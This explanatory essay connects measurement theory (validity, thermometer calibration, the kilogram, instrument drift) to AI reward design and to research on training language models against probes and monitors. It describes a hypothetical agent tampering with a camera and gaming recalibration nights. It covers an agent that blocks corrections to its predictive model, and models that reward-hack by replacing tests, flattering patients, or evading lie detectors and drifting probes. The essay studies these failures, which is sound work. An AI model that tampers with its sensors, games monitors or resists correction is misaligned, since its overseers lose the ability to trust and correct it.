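A target article by John and colleagues makes a similar argument about *proxy failure* across a range of disciplines. *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) discusses their account, in which a regulator needs a proxy simple enough to "feasibly be observed, rewarded, and pursued". Such a proxy is *legible*, but simplifying it may make it less faithful to the goal.

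Higgins and colleagues reply that psychology, the discipline that developed validity theory, has the same problem. One of their examples is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item measure of social ability. Researchers nearly always add the items into one score, although several studies have found that a single underlying factor fits the answers poorly. In one country, the structure of the answers varied between ethnic and linguistic groups. In a meta-analysis, half the estimates of the test's internal consistency fell below the usual standard. Researchers still compare populations by their total scores.

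They blame what they call *proxy pruning*. Evidence of validity should come from many sources, including a theory of the construct, but some kinds are much easier to report. Authors and journals settle for those, and "validated" comes to mean that a paper contains certain statistics.

This extends the idea, because nobody taking the Eyes Test has to be gaming it. The researchers are the ones under pressure, and the proxy that fails is the evidence for the measure. This also complicates the unified account. Manheim and Garrabrant separate the variants because people who use one name for all of them miss how differently they work, and the remedies do differ. Repeated measurement reduces regressional error, but it would not have detected Volkswagen's defeat device. Unpredictable road tests would detect one, but they wouldn't help a psychologist define "social ability". The shared explanation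 is a reason to look for problems wherever a score has consequences, but it isn't enough to choose the right check.

The reply by Higgins and colleagues describes research on wellbeing in which some authors prefer whichever measure correlates best with income, governance and freedom, without first deciding what wellbeing is. A designer could make the same mistake with the vault by trying a hundred readouts of the predictor's activations and keeping the one that agrees best with the camera. The chosen readout would most likely measure what the camera shows.

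## Calibration and drift when the quantity cannot be seen directly

Choosing a readout because it agrees with the camera calibrates the readout against the camera. The vault's owners have a better standard, because they can open the door and look inside. Nobody can see a temperature directly, but people learned to measure temperatures to within a fraction of a degree by making assumptions about their instruments and materials. An agent optimizing for a high score could exploit assumptions of the same kind.

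### Learning to measure temperature

A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, and its user needs a law that turns heights into temperatures. To find that law by experiment, somebody would have to record heights alongside temperatures, which seems to require a working thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of that name, gives the general form. A scientist who can't observe a quantity X infers it from an observable quantity Y, using a law

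$$X = f(Y)$$

but testing f would take known values of both X and Y. In the vault, X is whether the diamond is there, Y is the image, and the measurement model supplies f.

Thermometer makers couldn't ignore the problem, because their instruments disagreed. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, which served as 0 and 100, but not in between:

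| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

Even a thermometer's two end points rested on an assumption. NYU's notes cite Chang's warning that a benchmark such as boiling is useful only if it always happens at the same temperature, and checking this seems to require a thermometer.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to calculate true temperatures by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up halfway between the two. On a scale from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one, so De Luc favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808 and held that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought. Measuring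 how much heat water needs per degree would have settled the matter, but that measurement required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

In results published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault evaluated thermometers with almost no theory of heat by testing whether those of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers read 360.5 and 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340, so Regnault chose air. His test assumes little more than that an object has only one temperature at a time. However, passing doesn't show that a type of thermometer is accurate, and two types could both pass and still disagree with each other.

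Chang's answer to the problem is *epistemic iteration*, which The HPS Podcast summarizes as starting inquiry from an imperfect position and using the results to correct that position. The thermometer in Cronbach and Meehl's example developed this way. People first trusted it because it agreed with touch, and later trusted it more than touch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people don't have to settle what temperature is before measuring it, because the concept and the instruments improve together.

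The owners of the vault could proceed in the same way. They could trust the camera provisionally, open the door on a few nights, correct the measurement model, and use the better model to decide which nights to inspect next. But mercury expands in the same way whichever law a physicist believes. A policy in training adapts to the current model, so each correction changes what the policy does, and the next round starts with a different source of error. (For wellbeing, the method may not work even without an agent. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, doubts that successive correction can settle what questionnaires about quality of life should measure, because the answer depends partly on ethics.)

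### Calibration as modelling

The first thermometer had to be calibrated without known temperatures. Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, argues that this is possible because calibrating an instrument means building and testing a model of the whole measurement process. The measurement results are the values that make such models predict best and fit together best. Measurement standards help keep large networks of instruments consistent, but on this view they aren't strictly necessary.

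Calibration produces a *calibration function*, which in Tal's survey relates the possible values of the quantity, the possible indications of the device, and any outside influences on the device. For the camera, these influences include the lighting and whatever covers the lens. A "black-box" function fitted to guarded nights would leave out what covers the lens, as the faulty vault model does.

Tal's account explains how calibration can begin, but coherence protects the owners only to the extent that they test it. A planner that has seen ten good images from a camera with a photograph in front of it could conclude that photographs keep diamonds safe, and its model would still be coherent and predict the footage well.

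Metrologists distinguish calibration from adjustment. Calibration, in JCGM's definition, ends with a rule for turning an instrument's indications into results, such as "subtract two degrees". Adjustment changes the instrument so that it gives the right indication, for instance by turning a screw, and the instrument then needs a new calibration. Fitting a new readout to an unchanged neural network resembles calibration, while training the network further resembles adjustment and may make an earlier readout incorrect.

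*Uncertainty* is a number that describes the spread of the values attributed to a quantity. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* adds that it is based on the information used. A model that has no information about photographs can therefore state its uncertainty correctly given the information it does have and still be badly wrong.

*Traceability*, according to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, is the property of a result that a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects to a reference. Each calibration adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a freezer thermometer has an uncertainty of 0.1 degrees relative to a laboratory's thermometer, which has an uncertainty of 0.03 relative to a national standard, which is itself uncertain by 0.01. If these errors are independent, the total is

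$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.105$$

The description of the reference must also include when it was used, because references can change.

These definitions cover quantities, but "present or gone" is a category. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending them by giving each category a probability, which later steps in a chain can take as input. A belief state over "present" and "gone" has this form. One source of uncertainty the paper lists is that the same input can come from more than one category. For example, the same image of a diamond can come from either a full vault or a covered lens.

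### The kilogram and its copies

From 1889 until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept at Sèvres, near Paris. Countries received copies of the prototype and occasionally sent them back for comparison. By about 1990, the copies had gained, on average, roughly 50 micrograms relative to the prototype.

The prototype could not have lost mass in kilograms, because its mass was one kilogram by definition. Physically, it might have lost material, the copies might have gained some, or all of them might have gained at different rates. Weighing the cylinders against each other could reveal only differences between them. In 2019, scientists redefined the kilogram by fixing the numerical value of the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. The cylinder's mass then had to be measured, and was initially uncertain by about 10 micrograms.

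A designer could give a sensor the status that the prototype had. If "the diamond is safe" means "the camera shows a diamond", the photograph accomplishes the task without tampering. This is a form of *operationalism*, the physicist Percy Bridgman's early view that a concept means the operation that measures it. Tal lists "automatic reliability" among its problems, because an operation can't give a wrong result about something it defines. Strictly, two cameras would also measure two different kinds of safety, so a disagreement between them would not show that either was wrong.

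*Conventionalism* allows more freedom in choosing the standard. According to *Timekeeping Beyond Human Whim* (2026), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap held the strongest form of this view, that any standard for measuring time is equally valid. Tal objects that scientists choose standards for empirical reasons, as Regnault did, and improve them gradually. The owners of the vault have a simpler objection to a standard chosen by convention, because they wanted a diamond before they bought a camera and a definition can't change what they wanted.

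A standard that can't be wrong is especially risky when somebody benefits from changing it. Suppose a gold merchant had owned the prototype kilogram and filed a gram off it. Every "kilogram" of gold sold afterwards would have contained a gram less, yet by definition every customer would still have received full weight. The scientists at Sèvres had nothing to gain from altering the prototype, and they could compare it with copies and physical theory. A policy rewarded for r(o), like the merchant, can benefit from altering the standard, and the reward gives it no incentive to check the standard.

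### Trained models as instruments

A state-based objective uses a trained model where a physicist would use a thermometer. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, asks when the output of such a model deserves to be called a measurement, and proposes *measurement stability* as one requirement. Take all the models that a training procedure could legitimately have produced for the same quantity, for instance by training again on new data. The measurement is stable if, for any two of these models, every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

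$$m_1(o, c) \approx m_2(o, c)$$

up to harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. (The full definition also lets the models convert the observation into different inputs.) The requirement resembles Regnault's comparability, applied to trained models instead of glass tubes.

The usual tests of a model don't establish stability. Suppose one model of air temperature gives T + 0.1(T − 20) when the true temperature is T, and another gives T − 0.1(T − 20). Their errors are the same size at every temperature, so the average size of the error can't distinguish them. But on a 30-degree day they give 31 and 29, and on a 10-degree day they give 9 and 11. Switching from the first to the second would make summers appear cooler and winters warmer, even if the weather hadn't changed.

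Žliobaitė found a disagreement of this kind in real data. She trained two linear models to estimate temperature from an early period of a public air-quality dataset, then tested them on a later period, after a gap. Both models used humidity, and each also used chemical sensors that the other did not. Their average errors were similar in both periods. On the later data, their stated uncertainties were about equally well calibrated, and adding random noise to the inputs worsened their estimates to a similar degree. But the difference between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

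Žliobaitė concludes that neither model can count as the valid one, because the measured value depends on which model is used. The sensor sets were chosen so that both models would predict well, so the experiment shows that instability can occur despite good test results, but not how often it does. Models that fail the requirement may still be useful for prediction or ranking. For a reward, though, a difference between models that varies with the state matters, because switching models could change which policy scores best.

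Žliobaitė points out that stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the owners trained the faulty vault model ten times on footage from guarded nights, all ten versions might score the photograph near 0.864. They would agree on every image but would all be wrong about the photograph.

Agreement between different methods is better evidence, as Campbell and Fiske argued. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and critics thought his temperatures far too high. NYU's notes quote Chang as saying that the critics' standards were "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and report his view that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Those standards included the time a hot object takes to cool and the expansion of air, which were unlikely to share a mistake about clay, whereas ten versions of one vault model are not independent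 in this way.

### When the meaning of a belief changes

Retraining a model can make a reward function misread its internal numbers, even if the new model is as accurate as the old one. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). After an update, it represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the numbers in the old order would encourage the opposite behaviour. The relation between the model's internal numbers and the states they represent has drifted, even though the world has not changed and the sensors work perfectly.

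Suppose the reward function in the vault reads the first of two numbers, the probability that the diamond is present. Each day begins with a diamond in the vault, and the model is correct about everything, including photographs. Guarding then earns 0.80 on average, and taping up the photograph earns 0.40. If an overnight update swaps the two numbers, the reward function will instead reward the probability that the diamond is gone. On the second day, guarding will earn 0.20 and taping up the photograph 0.60. The agent will therefore tape up the photograph because doing so takes time away from guarding, not because it deceives anyone.

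On the first day, the agent's response to the update depends on how it plans. An agent is *time-inconsistent* if its objective changes between steps. A *TI-considering* agent predicts how its future self will act after such a change, while a *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present objective would control all its later actions. The table shows what each agent forecasts for the two days using its present model and reward function.

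| Agent | If the update goes ahead | If the agent blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 |
| TI-ignoring | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 |

The TI-considering agent would give up as much as 0.40 to block the update. This illustrates Claim 8, that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the incentive follows the path

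$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A_2 \to B_3 \to R_3$$

where the second symbol is the next day's predictive model. Today's action affects tomorrow's model, which affects tomorrow's action and therefore what happens to the diamond, as today's model would judge it. The agent could also let the model change if it could change the reward function to match, but the claim assumes that the reward function stays fixed.

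The TI-ignoring agent expects 1.60 either way, so it has no reason to interfere. More generally, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model (Claim 9). To rule out another possible incentive, Everitt and colleagues also have the agent assume that its future selves won't treat a new model as information about the world.

A TI-considering agent blocks the swap, which happens to serve the owners, but it may also block useful corrections. If it believed that photographs keep diamonds safe, it would expect a corrected model to leave future diamonds unprotected, so it would have a reason to prevent the correction. The TI-ignoring agent would accept the correction, but it would also accept the swap, and then earn 1.20 by its original standard instead of the 1.60 it expected. Under Claim 9, it is therefore up to people to notice when the meaning of the numbers has changed.

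Both claims also assume that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that neither the model nor its beliefs directly affect the outside world. Monitoring can break this assumption. If the owners read the model's belief every evening and send more guards when it falls, the belief affects the diamond's safety. An agent may then have a reason to change its model so that the owners see low numbers, even though the reward alone gives it no reason to do so.

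### Correcting drift with a reference

The usual way to detect drift is to measure something whose value is already known. Let q be the true quantity and d the instrument's drift. The reference is supposed to have the value r₀ but really has the value r. When the instrument measures the reference, it reads r + d. The owners attribute the whole difference from r₀ to drift and subtract it from their later readings:

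$$(q + d) - (r + d - r_0) = q - (r - r_0)$$

Subtracting the reference reading cancels the drift, but any change in the reference itself remains in full, with its sign reversed. An agent that wants higher readings can therefore lower the reference, as the merchant did by filing the prototype to make it lighter.

Some instruments drift enough to need frequent correction. *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?* (2024) compares 18 cheap carbon dioxide sensors with an accurate reference sensor at the same Swiss monitoring station from 2017 to 2019. One cheap sensor consistently read too low, by an amount that changed over time. Since weather can also affect the errors, the analysis resampled the data to make conditions comparable across periods. The sensors still drifted in significantly different ways, so one correction for all of them would not have been enough.

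The researchers had switched off the sensors' automatic correction. Such corrections usually assume that the lowest recent reading came from fresh outdoor air, which contains around 420 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Suppose an AI system controls the ventilation in an office and earns reward for low readings from a sensor with this correction switched on. If the system never lets the level fall below 820, the sensor will eventually treat 820 as fresh air and subtract 400 from every reading. The readings will then be low even though the office is still stuffy. The system can cause this error without touching the sensor, because it controls the air that the sensor uses as its reference.

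**Freezing the instrument.** The owners could keep the model from recoding its beliefs by freezing it together with its readout. The pair would then always respond in the same way to the same image. But the camera can still age. If its detection rate fell from 0.95 to 0.80, a frozen copy of the faulty model would give guarding an average reward of 0.70 instead of 0.80, although the diamond was as safe as before. The agent would still earn 0.864 with the photograph, so its gain from tampering would grow from 0.064 to about 0.16. The agent can also exploit a frozen instrument without influencing it, because the instrument's errors don't change while the agent searches for them.

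The owners could correct for the ageing lens by opening the door on some nights and re-estimating the camera's error rates. But the agent could behave differently on those nights, for example by lighting an empty vault so well that the camera almost never reported a diamond by mistake. Every reading taken during the recalibration would be accurate, though the conditions would not be typical. If the owners then lowered their estimate of the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.01, the agent would earn 0.984 for the photograph on later nights.

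Owners who can't open the door might calibrate a new probe against an old one. The philosopher Jalloh, who writes about gauges for very high pressures, points out that calibrating one process against another assumes that both measure the same quantity. If the old probe tracked what the camera shows, the new one will learn to track that too.

Laboratories often mix known samples in with the unknown ones. *WiNNbeta* (2024) describes a study that measured 1,432 substances in each of 1,540 blood samples, along with samples drawn from a single pool of plasma. Because the pooled samples were identical, large differences between them had to come from the measurement process, so the researchers used them to judge whether their drift correction worked. They also checked three fatty acids in a different laboratory with a different technique, which guards against errors that affect every sample in the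 same way.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this practice for laboratories in which AI systems choose the experiments. People would decide in advance how far the reference results may stray, and would quarantine the affected data and recalibrate if the results went beyond that limit. Setting the limit in advance prevents anyone from excusing a bad result afterwards.

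In the vault, the owners could achieve the same thing by taking the diamond out at random, as in the earlier probe of the camera. They could do this on 20 nights and raise the alarm if the camera showed a diamond on six or more. If the camera had not been tampered with but wrongly showed a diamond 10% of the time, the test would raise the alarm about 1% of the time. A photograph that was always up would always set it off, but one that was up on a random fifth of nights would do so only about half the time. As with the probe, the agent must not be able to recognize the test nights. Quarantine is also harder in reinforcement learning, because the policy has already learned from the suspect rewards. The owners would have to discard the data and also return to a version of the policy saved before the last good test.

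**Anchor items.** School tests need new questions every year, so a rise in the average score may mean that pupils know more or that the test is easier. To tell which, testers repeat some old questions, called *anchor items*. Suppose last year's average was 60% on both the anchors and the rest of the test. This year, pupils again get 60% of the anchors right but only 55% of the new questions. Since they seem to know as much as last year's pupils, the new questions must be harder, and the testers add five points to make the scores comparable.

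Leaked anchors can distort the whole scale. Suppose this year's pupils know no more than last year's and get 60% right on new questions that are as hard as the anchors. Teachers have drilled the anchors, however, so pupils get 70% of those right. The testers will conclude that the pupils have improved by ten points and that the new questions are ten points harder than the anchors. They will then raise the scores on the new questions from 60 to 70, even though pupils weren't drilled on those. Testers can drop a single anchor that suddenly becomes easier than the others, but this doesn't help if all the anchors leak together.

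The equivalent for a state-based objective is a stored set of recordings for which people know the true state. The owners would run every new version of the model on the same recordings. This check would catch Everitt and colleagues' swapped numbers, because the score for a recording of a safe diamond would drop from 0.9 to 0.1. The owners could then refit the readout before using it as a reward. The check would also show whether an update had changed the score of a known photograph, but it couldn't reveal a new error on a trick that none of the recordings contained.

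The recordings protect the objective only if the agent can't reach them. If the agent could swap the labels "present" and "gone", the owners would fit a readout that rewarded an empty vault, and that readout would pass the next check against the same labels. Secrecy also matters, because a model trained on the recordings could score them correctly without judging other footage any better. The owners would therefore have to store the recordings outside the training system and add new cases from nights when they opened the door themselves.

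## Training a model on readings of internal states

Nobody has built the vault, but researchers have begun to train real language models on readings of their activations. The hidden state in these experiments is usually whether a statement is true or whether an answer is honest.

### From a readout to a reward

The simplest readout is a *linear probe*. As a network processes a piece of text, its activations form a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

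$$q = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights, w, and the constant, c, so that q matches the labels on a set of examples. If the labels are "true" and "false", a total of 2 gives q = 0.88, which they read as an 88% chance that the text is true. They then set the reward to q or to an amount that depends on q.

Training on a probe's readings only approximates a state-based objective, because the network may represent the world incorrectly and the probe may misread that representation. If every book in a model's training data gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, training with a probe that reads the model's belief perfectly will reward the wrong year and penalize the right one.

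Dishonesty detectors also fail when the model is wrong about the world. The probes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) caught a lying model in 96–100% of cases but missed one that believed what it said. A probe can help detect a false statement only if the activations contain some sign that the statement is doubtful.

A probe can also track a proxy for the intended variable, as some did in the measurement-tampering benchmark. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than to whether the model believes it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) requires a probe to be accurate on new examples, work on unfamiliar topics, and avoid classifying statements that are neither true nor false.

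Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a proxy of this kind. They sorted pieces of a model's reasoning by the reward they had led to, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, on them. Its features distinguished good reasoning from bad with a score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, while an autoencoder trained without the rewards scored 0.01. But the features mostly picked up the form of a completed answer. Messick would call this construct-irrelevant variance, and a model trained on such features could earn reward by making its answers look finished.

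### Paying a model to correct itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce *hallucinations*, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

To get labelled claims, the researchers first had Gemma answer about 21,000 factual questions four times each. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and checked each one twice with web searches. The researchers treated a claim as undecided if the two checks gave different results. Of nearly five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were not, and 12% were undecided.

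Next, Gemma reconsidered each unsupported claim and either maintained, retracted or corrected it. Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of its retractions withdrew what they should have.

The researchers trained four probes on these data. Each is a small attention network, slightly more complicated than a linear probe. One finds claims in a text, another estimates the probability that a claim is false, and the other two estimate the probability that a correction or a retraction has worked.

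During training, a copy of Gemma, called the student, writes answers. When the probes give a claim at least a 70% chance of being false, the student makes 32 attempts to deal with it. The reward for a correction is roughly the probability that it worked. The reward for a retraction is at most 0.65 times that probability, because retracting is easier. Unreadable attempts lose 0.2, and vague ones get nothing. The reward for retractions drops further whenever they exceed 40% of the total.

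The student still learned to retract errors, the easier way to earn reward, before it learned to fix them. Over the first 60 training steps, the share of detected errors that it correctly retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share that it fixed fell from 4% to 3%. By step 360, it correctly retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

The probes do not read the student's activations during training. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the student's text, and the probes read the frozen copy. If y is the text, g the probe, h₀ the activations of the original model and h with a subscript θ those of the student, the two possible designs are

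$$r_{\text{frozen}} = g\big(h_0(y)\big) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{live}} = g\big(h_\theta(y)\big)$$

In the design on the left, the student can change its reward only by writing different text. In the design on the right, it could also do so by representing the same text differently. Freezing prevents this, but the student can still search for text that the probe misjudges, as with any frozen instrument.

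### Where the 58% comes from

With all the parts enabled, answers contained 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma's. Averages over three training runs show how much each part contributed.

| Arrangement | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained student, no corrections in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained student, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
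| The same, counting what the corrections repair | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes unaided. The 35 points arise because the model makes fewer mistakes after reading a correction, partly because it stops building on the error. Much of this effect needs no training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary by the researchers' employer, reports that inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by 24.9% in this way. With direct repairs included, the untrained model's total reduction was about 31%, more than half of the headline figure.

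The student made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, against 63.6 before, so it did not reduce its errors by claiming less. With corrections inserted, the number of claims fell to 59. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

The final 13 points are a net figure. In an average answer, the corrections resolved about 3.1 false claims, but the student also changed or withdrew about 0.9 true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of these wrongly flagged true claims, depending on the run, and afterwards it kept almost none. The rules reward successful corrections and retractions, and the two probes that judge them were trained only on cases in which the original claim lacked support. The reward therefore gave the student no incentive to keep a true claim that had been flagged.

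### Did the student game the probes?

Gemini's grades rose along with the student's rewards from the probes. With one attempt per error, the share of detected errors that the student fixed or correctly retracted went from 17% to 52%. If the student had been gaming the probes, its rewards would have risen without it getting better at handling its mistakes.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the probes still worked on the student. When they used the probes to pick the best of 32 attempts, the success rate was about 55% whether the probes read the student's activations or the original model's. Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations".

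The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The reward came from the frozen copy, so changing the student's own representations could not by itself raise its reward. The experiment shows that the probes still worked after ordinary training, but not that they would still work after training that rewarded a change in their readings. A LessWrong post, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, takes the opposing view that any technique for reading a model eventually degrades under optimisation pressure. Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimisation might change their result.

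Gemini supplied both the labels for training the probes and the final grades. If it wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes will learn to accept such claims too, and the evaluation will not count them as errors. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which limits this problem, but the evaluation still has no independent source of truth.

The alternative to a probe is often a worse reward or a much more expensive one. Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064 for the first 300 steps, compared with $3,818 for the probes. Gemma's own written grades were cheap, but in an earlier version of the project, a student trained on them hallucinated more. Gemma's activations contained information about errors that was missing from its written grades.

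### Random errors and systematic errors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used detectors for penalties instead of rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments, each with a loophole:

- In programming problems, the model could replace the function that tests its program.
- In medical questions, it earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
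- In short biographies, it earned extra reward for detail, even if it invented the detail.

Qwen found all three loopholes without prompting. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times with different *seeds*, numbers that set the order of the training data and other random choices.

In the programming environment, they kept the real tests, so they knew exactly when the model had cheated. This let them build simulated detectors that reversed the correct verdict at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. They compared these with two real detectors: a probe trained on examples of deception from other datasets, and a large language model used as a judge.

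Most runs with the real detectors still ended in cheating. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training, both in suppressing cheating and in preserving the model's ability to solve problems. Wong and colleagues made this comparison only in the programming environment.

The rewards help to explain the result. A program earns 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flagged answer loses 3. A cheat always passes, while an honest attempt passes about 35% of the time at the stage when cheating usually takes hold. If the detector's accuracy is a and its errors are random, the average rewards are

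$$\text{cheating} = 3.5 - 3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt} = 1.55 - 3(1-a)$$

According to Wong and colleagues, cheating earns 0.80 and an honest attempt earns 1.25 when the detector is 90% accurate. The two are equal at 82.5% accuracy. At 70%, cheating earns 1.40 and honesty only 0.65, so cheating should be the better choice. The 70% detector still did at least as well as the real detectors, which indicates how badly the real ones failed.

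The model can't learn to exploit random errors, because every way of cheating has the same chance of a penalty. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common ways to cheat, and a detector always catches nine of them but never the tenth. At first it also catches 90% of cheats. But the nine ways it catches earn 0.50 and the tenth earns 3.50, so training moves the model toward the tenth and the detection rate falls toward zero. This bias depends on the policy, like the faulty vault model's, and a test before training can't reveal how much it will matter.

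The real detectors showed the same gap between early tests and later performance. In the biography environment, a probe caught 68% of the invented material in a labelled dataset but only about 30% of what Qwen invented during training. Four language-model judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to hold up better during it.

A second judge was less of a safeguard than it might seem, because the judges' errors were correlated. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge that set the penalties fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three other judges that had not been used in training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%.

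### When the probe's readings drift

Unlike Prasad and colleagues, Wong and colleagues let their probes read the model in training. To see whether the readings kept their meaning, they gave the same text to the trained model and to the original and compared the scores:

$$\text{drift} = g\big(h_\theta(y)\big) - g\big(h_0(y)\big)$$

A drift of −0.32 means an answer that scores 0.80 on the original model's activations scores 0.48 on the trained model's. The text is identical, so the whole difference comes from the representation.

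The researchers also trained a probe on the programming task itself, using answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat. They used this probe to penalize the model in repeats of those three runs and in seven runs with new seeds.

| Probe's training examples | Runs | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other datasets | usual seeds | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
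| The programming task | new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| The programming task | repeated seeds | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The task-specific probe stayed calibrated only when the model was trained on the same data in the same order as before. Its relation to cheating therefore varied even between runs of the same program on the same task. Developers can rarely repeat a run, because they would have to pay for a full training run that goes wrong before starting the one they want. The evidence for zero drift also comes from only three seeds.

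The probe suppressed cheating on the new seeds as well, even though its readings had drifted. Developers who watched only the model's behaviour would have seen no problem and might have kept trusting the scores.

The penalty seems to have caused much of the drift. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, the probe's readings did not drift, although some runs still ended in cheating. Drift also tended to be larger when the detector contributed more to the reward, but the correlation was weak (−0.24).

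When a probe's readings drift, the model may have lost the information or may now store it differently. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring a fixed probe alongside newly fitted ones before deciding which has happened. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) made such a comparison. As its model trained, a fixed probe's scores fell for harmful and harmless answers alike, until it no longer flagged the harmful ones. A fresh probe could still tell the two kinds of answer apart. In effect, the fixed probe's baseline had shifted, which its owners could correct with new labelled examples.

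How often they would need to do so is unclear. Probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps, and the paper calls for an explicit recalibration procedure whenever developers monitor a model that is still learning. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that a measured change in a representation does not by itself mean that a probe has stopped working, and the probes of Prasad and colleagues still worked after 360 steps. These results suggest that drift depends on the kind of training, so developers have to measure it each time.

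### Lie detectors that decide who checks an answer

A readout can also influence training without setting the reward directly. In *preference learning*, people or models compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, 2025) proposes adding a lie detector to the comparison step. Answers that the detector flags go to an expensive evaluator who can recognize lies, and the rest go to a cheap one who can't.

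*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on language models with up to 405 billion parameters. Most of the data came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts given to an AI system, including sensitive ones, followed by a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. The detector is a linear probe that reads the middle layer of the original model.

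The researchers simulated both evaluators. A truthful answer scores 1, a lie that the detector misses scores 2, and a lie that it catches scores −1. A standard formula turns the scores into choices:

$$P(\text{choose the lie}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

A lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time when the detector misses it and 12% of the time when the detector catches it. Overall, the lie wins 36% of comparisons if the detector catches 60% of lies, and 13% if it catches 99%.

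Even the weaker detector produces labels that usually favour honest answers. But a reward model that learns which lies the detector tends to miss can score those lies above honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how strongly each reward model preferred such lies, and found that the final policy deceived more when this preference was stronger.

Their main result concerns *undetected deception*, the share of a policy's answers that are deceptive and that the detector misses. When the detector caught 99% of lies, this share fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for the one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. The Llama trend was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. The researchers could do only a few runs at the largest size.

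Better lie detection probably accounts for little of the improvement, since the detector separated lies from truth almost perfectly at every model size. Hollinsworth and colleagues point instead to the training before reinforcement learning, when each model learned to imitate the preferred answers. The larger models were more honest after this stage, and reinforcement learning then kept every policy close to this starting point by limiting how far its answers could shift.

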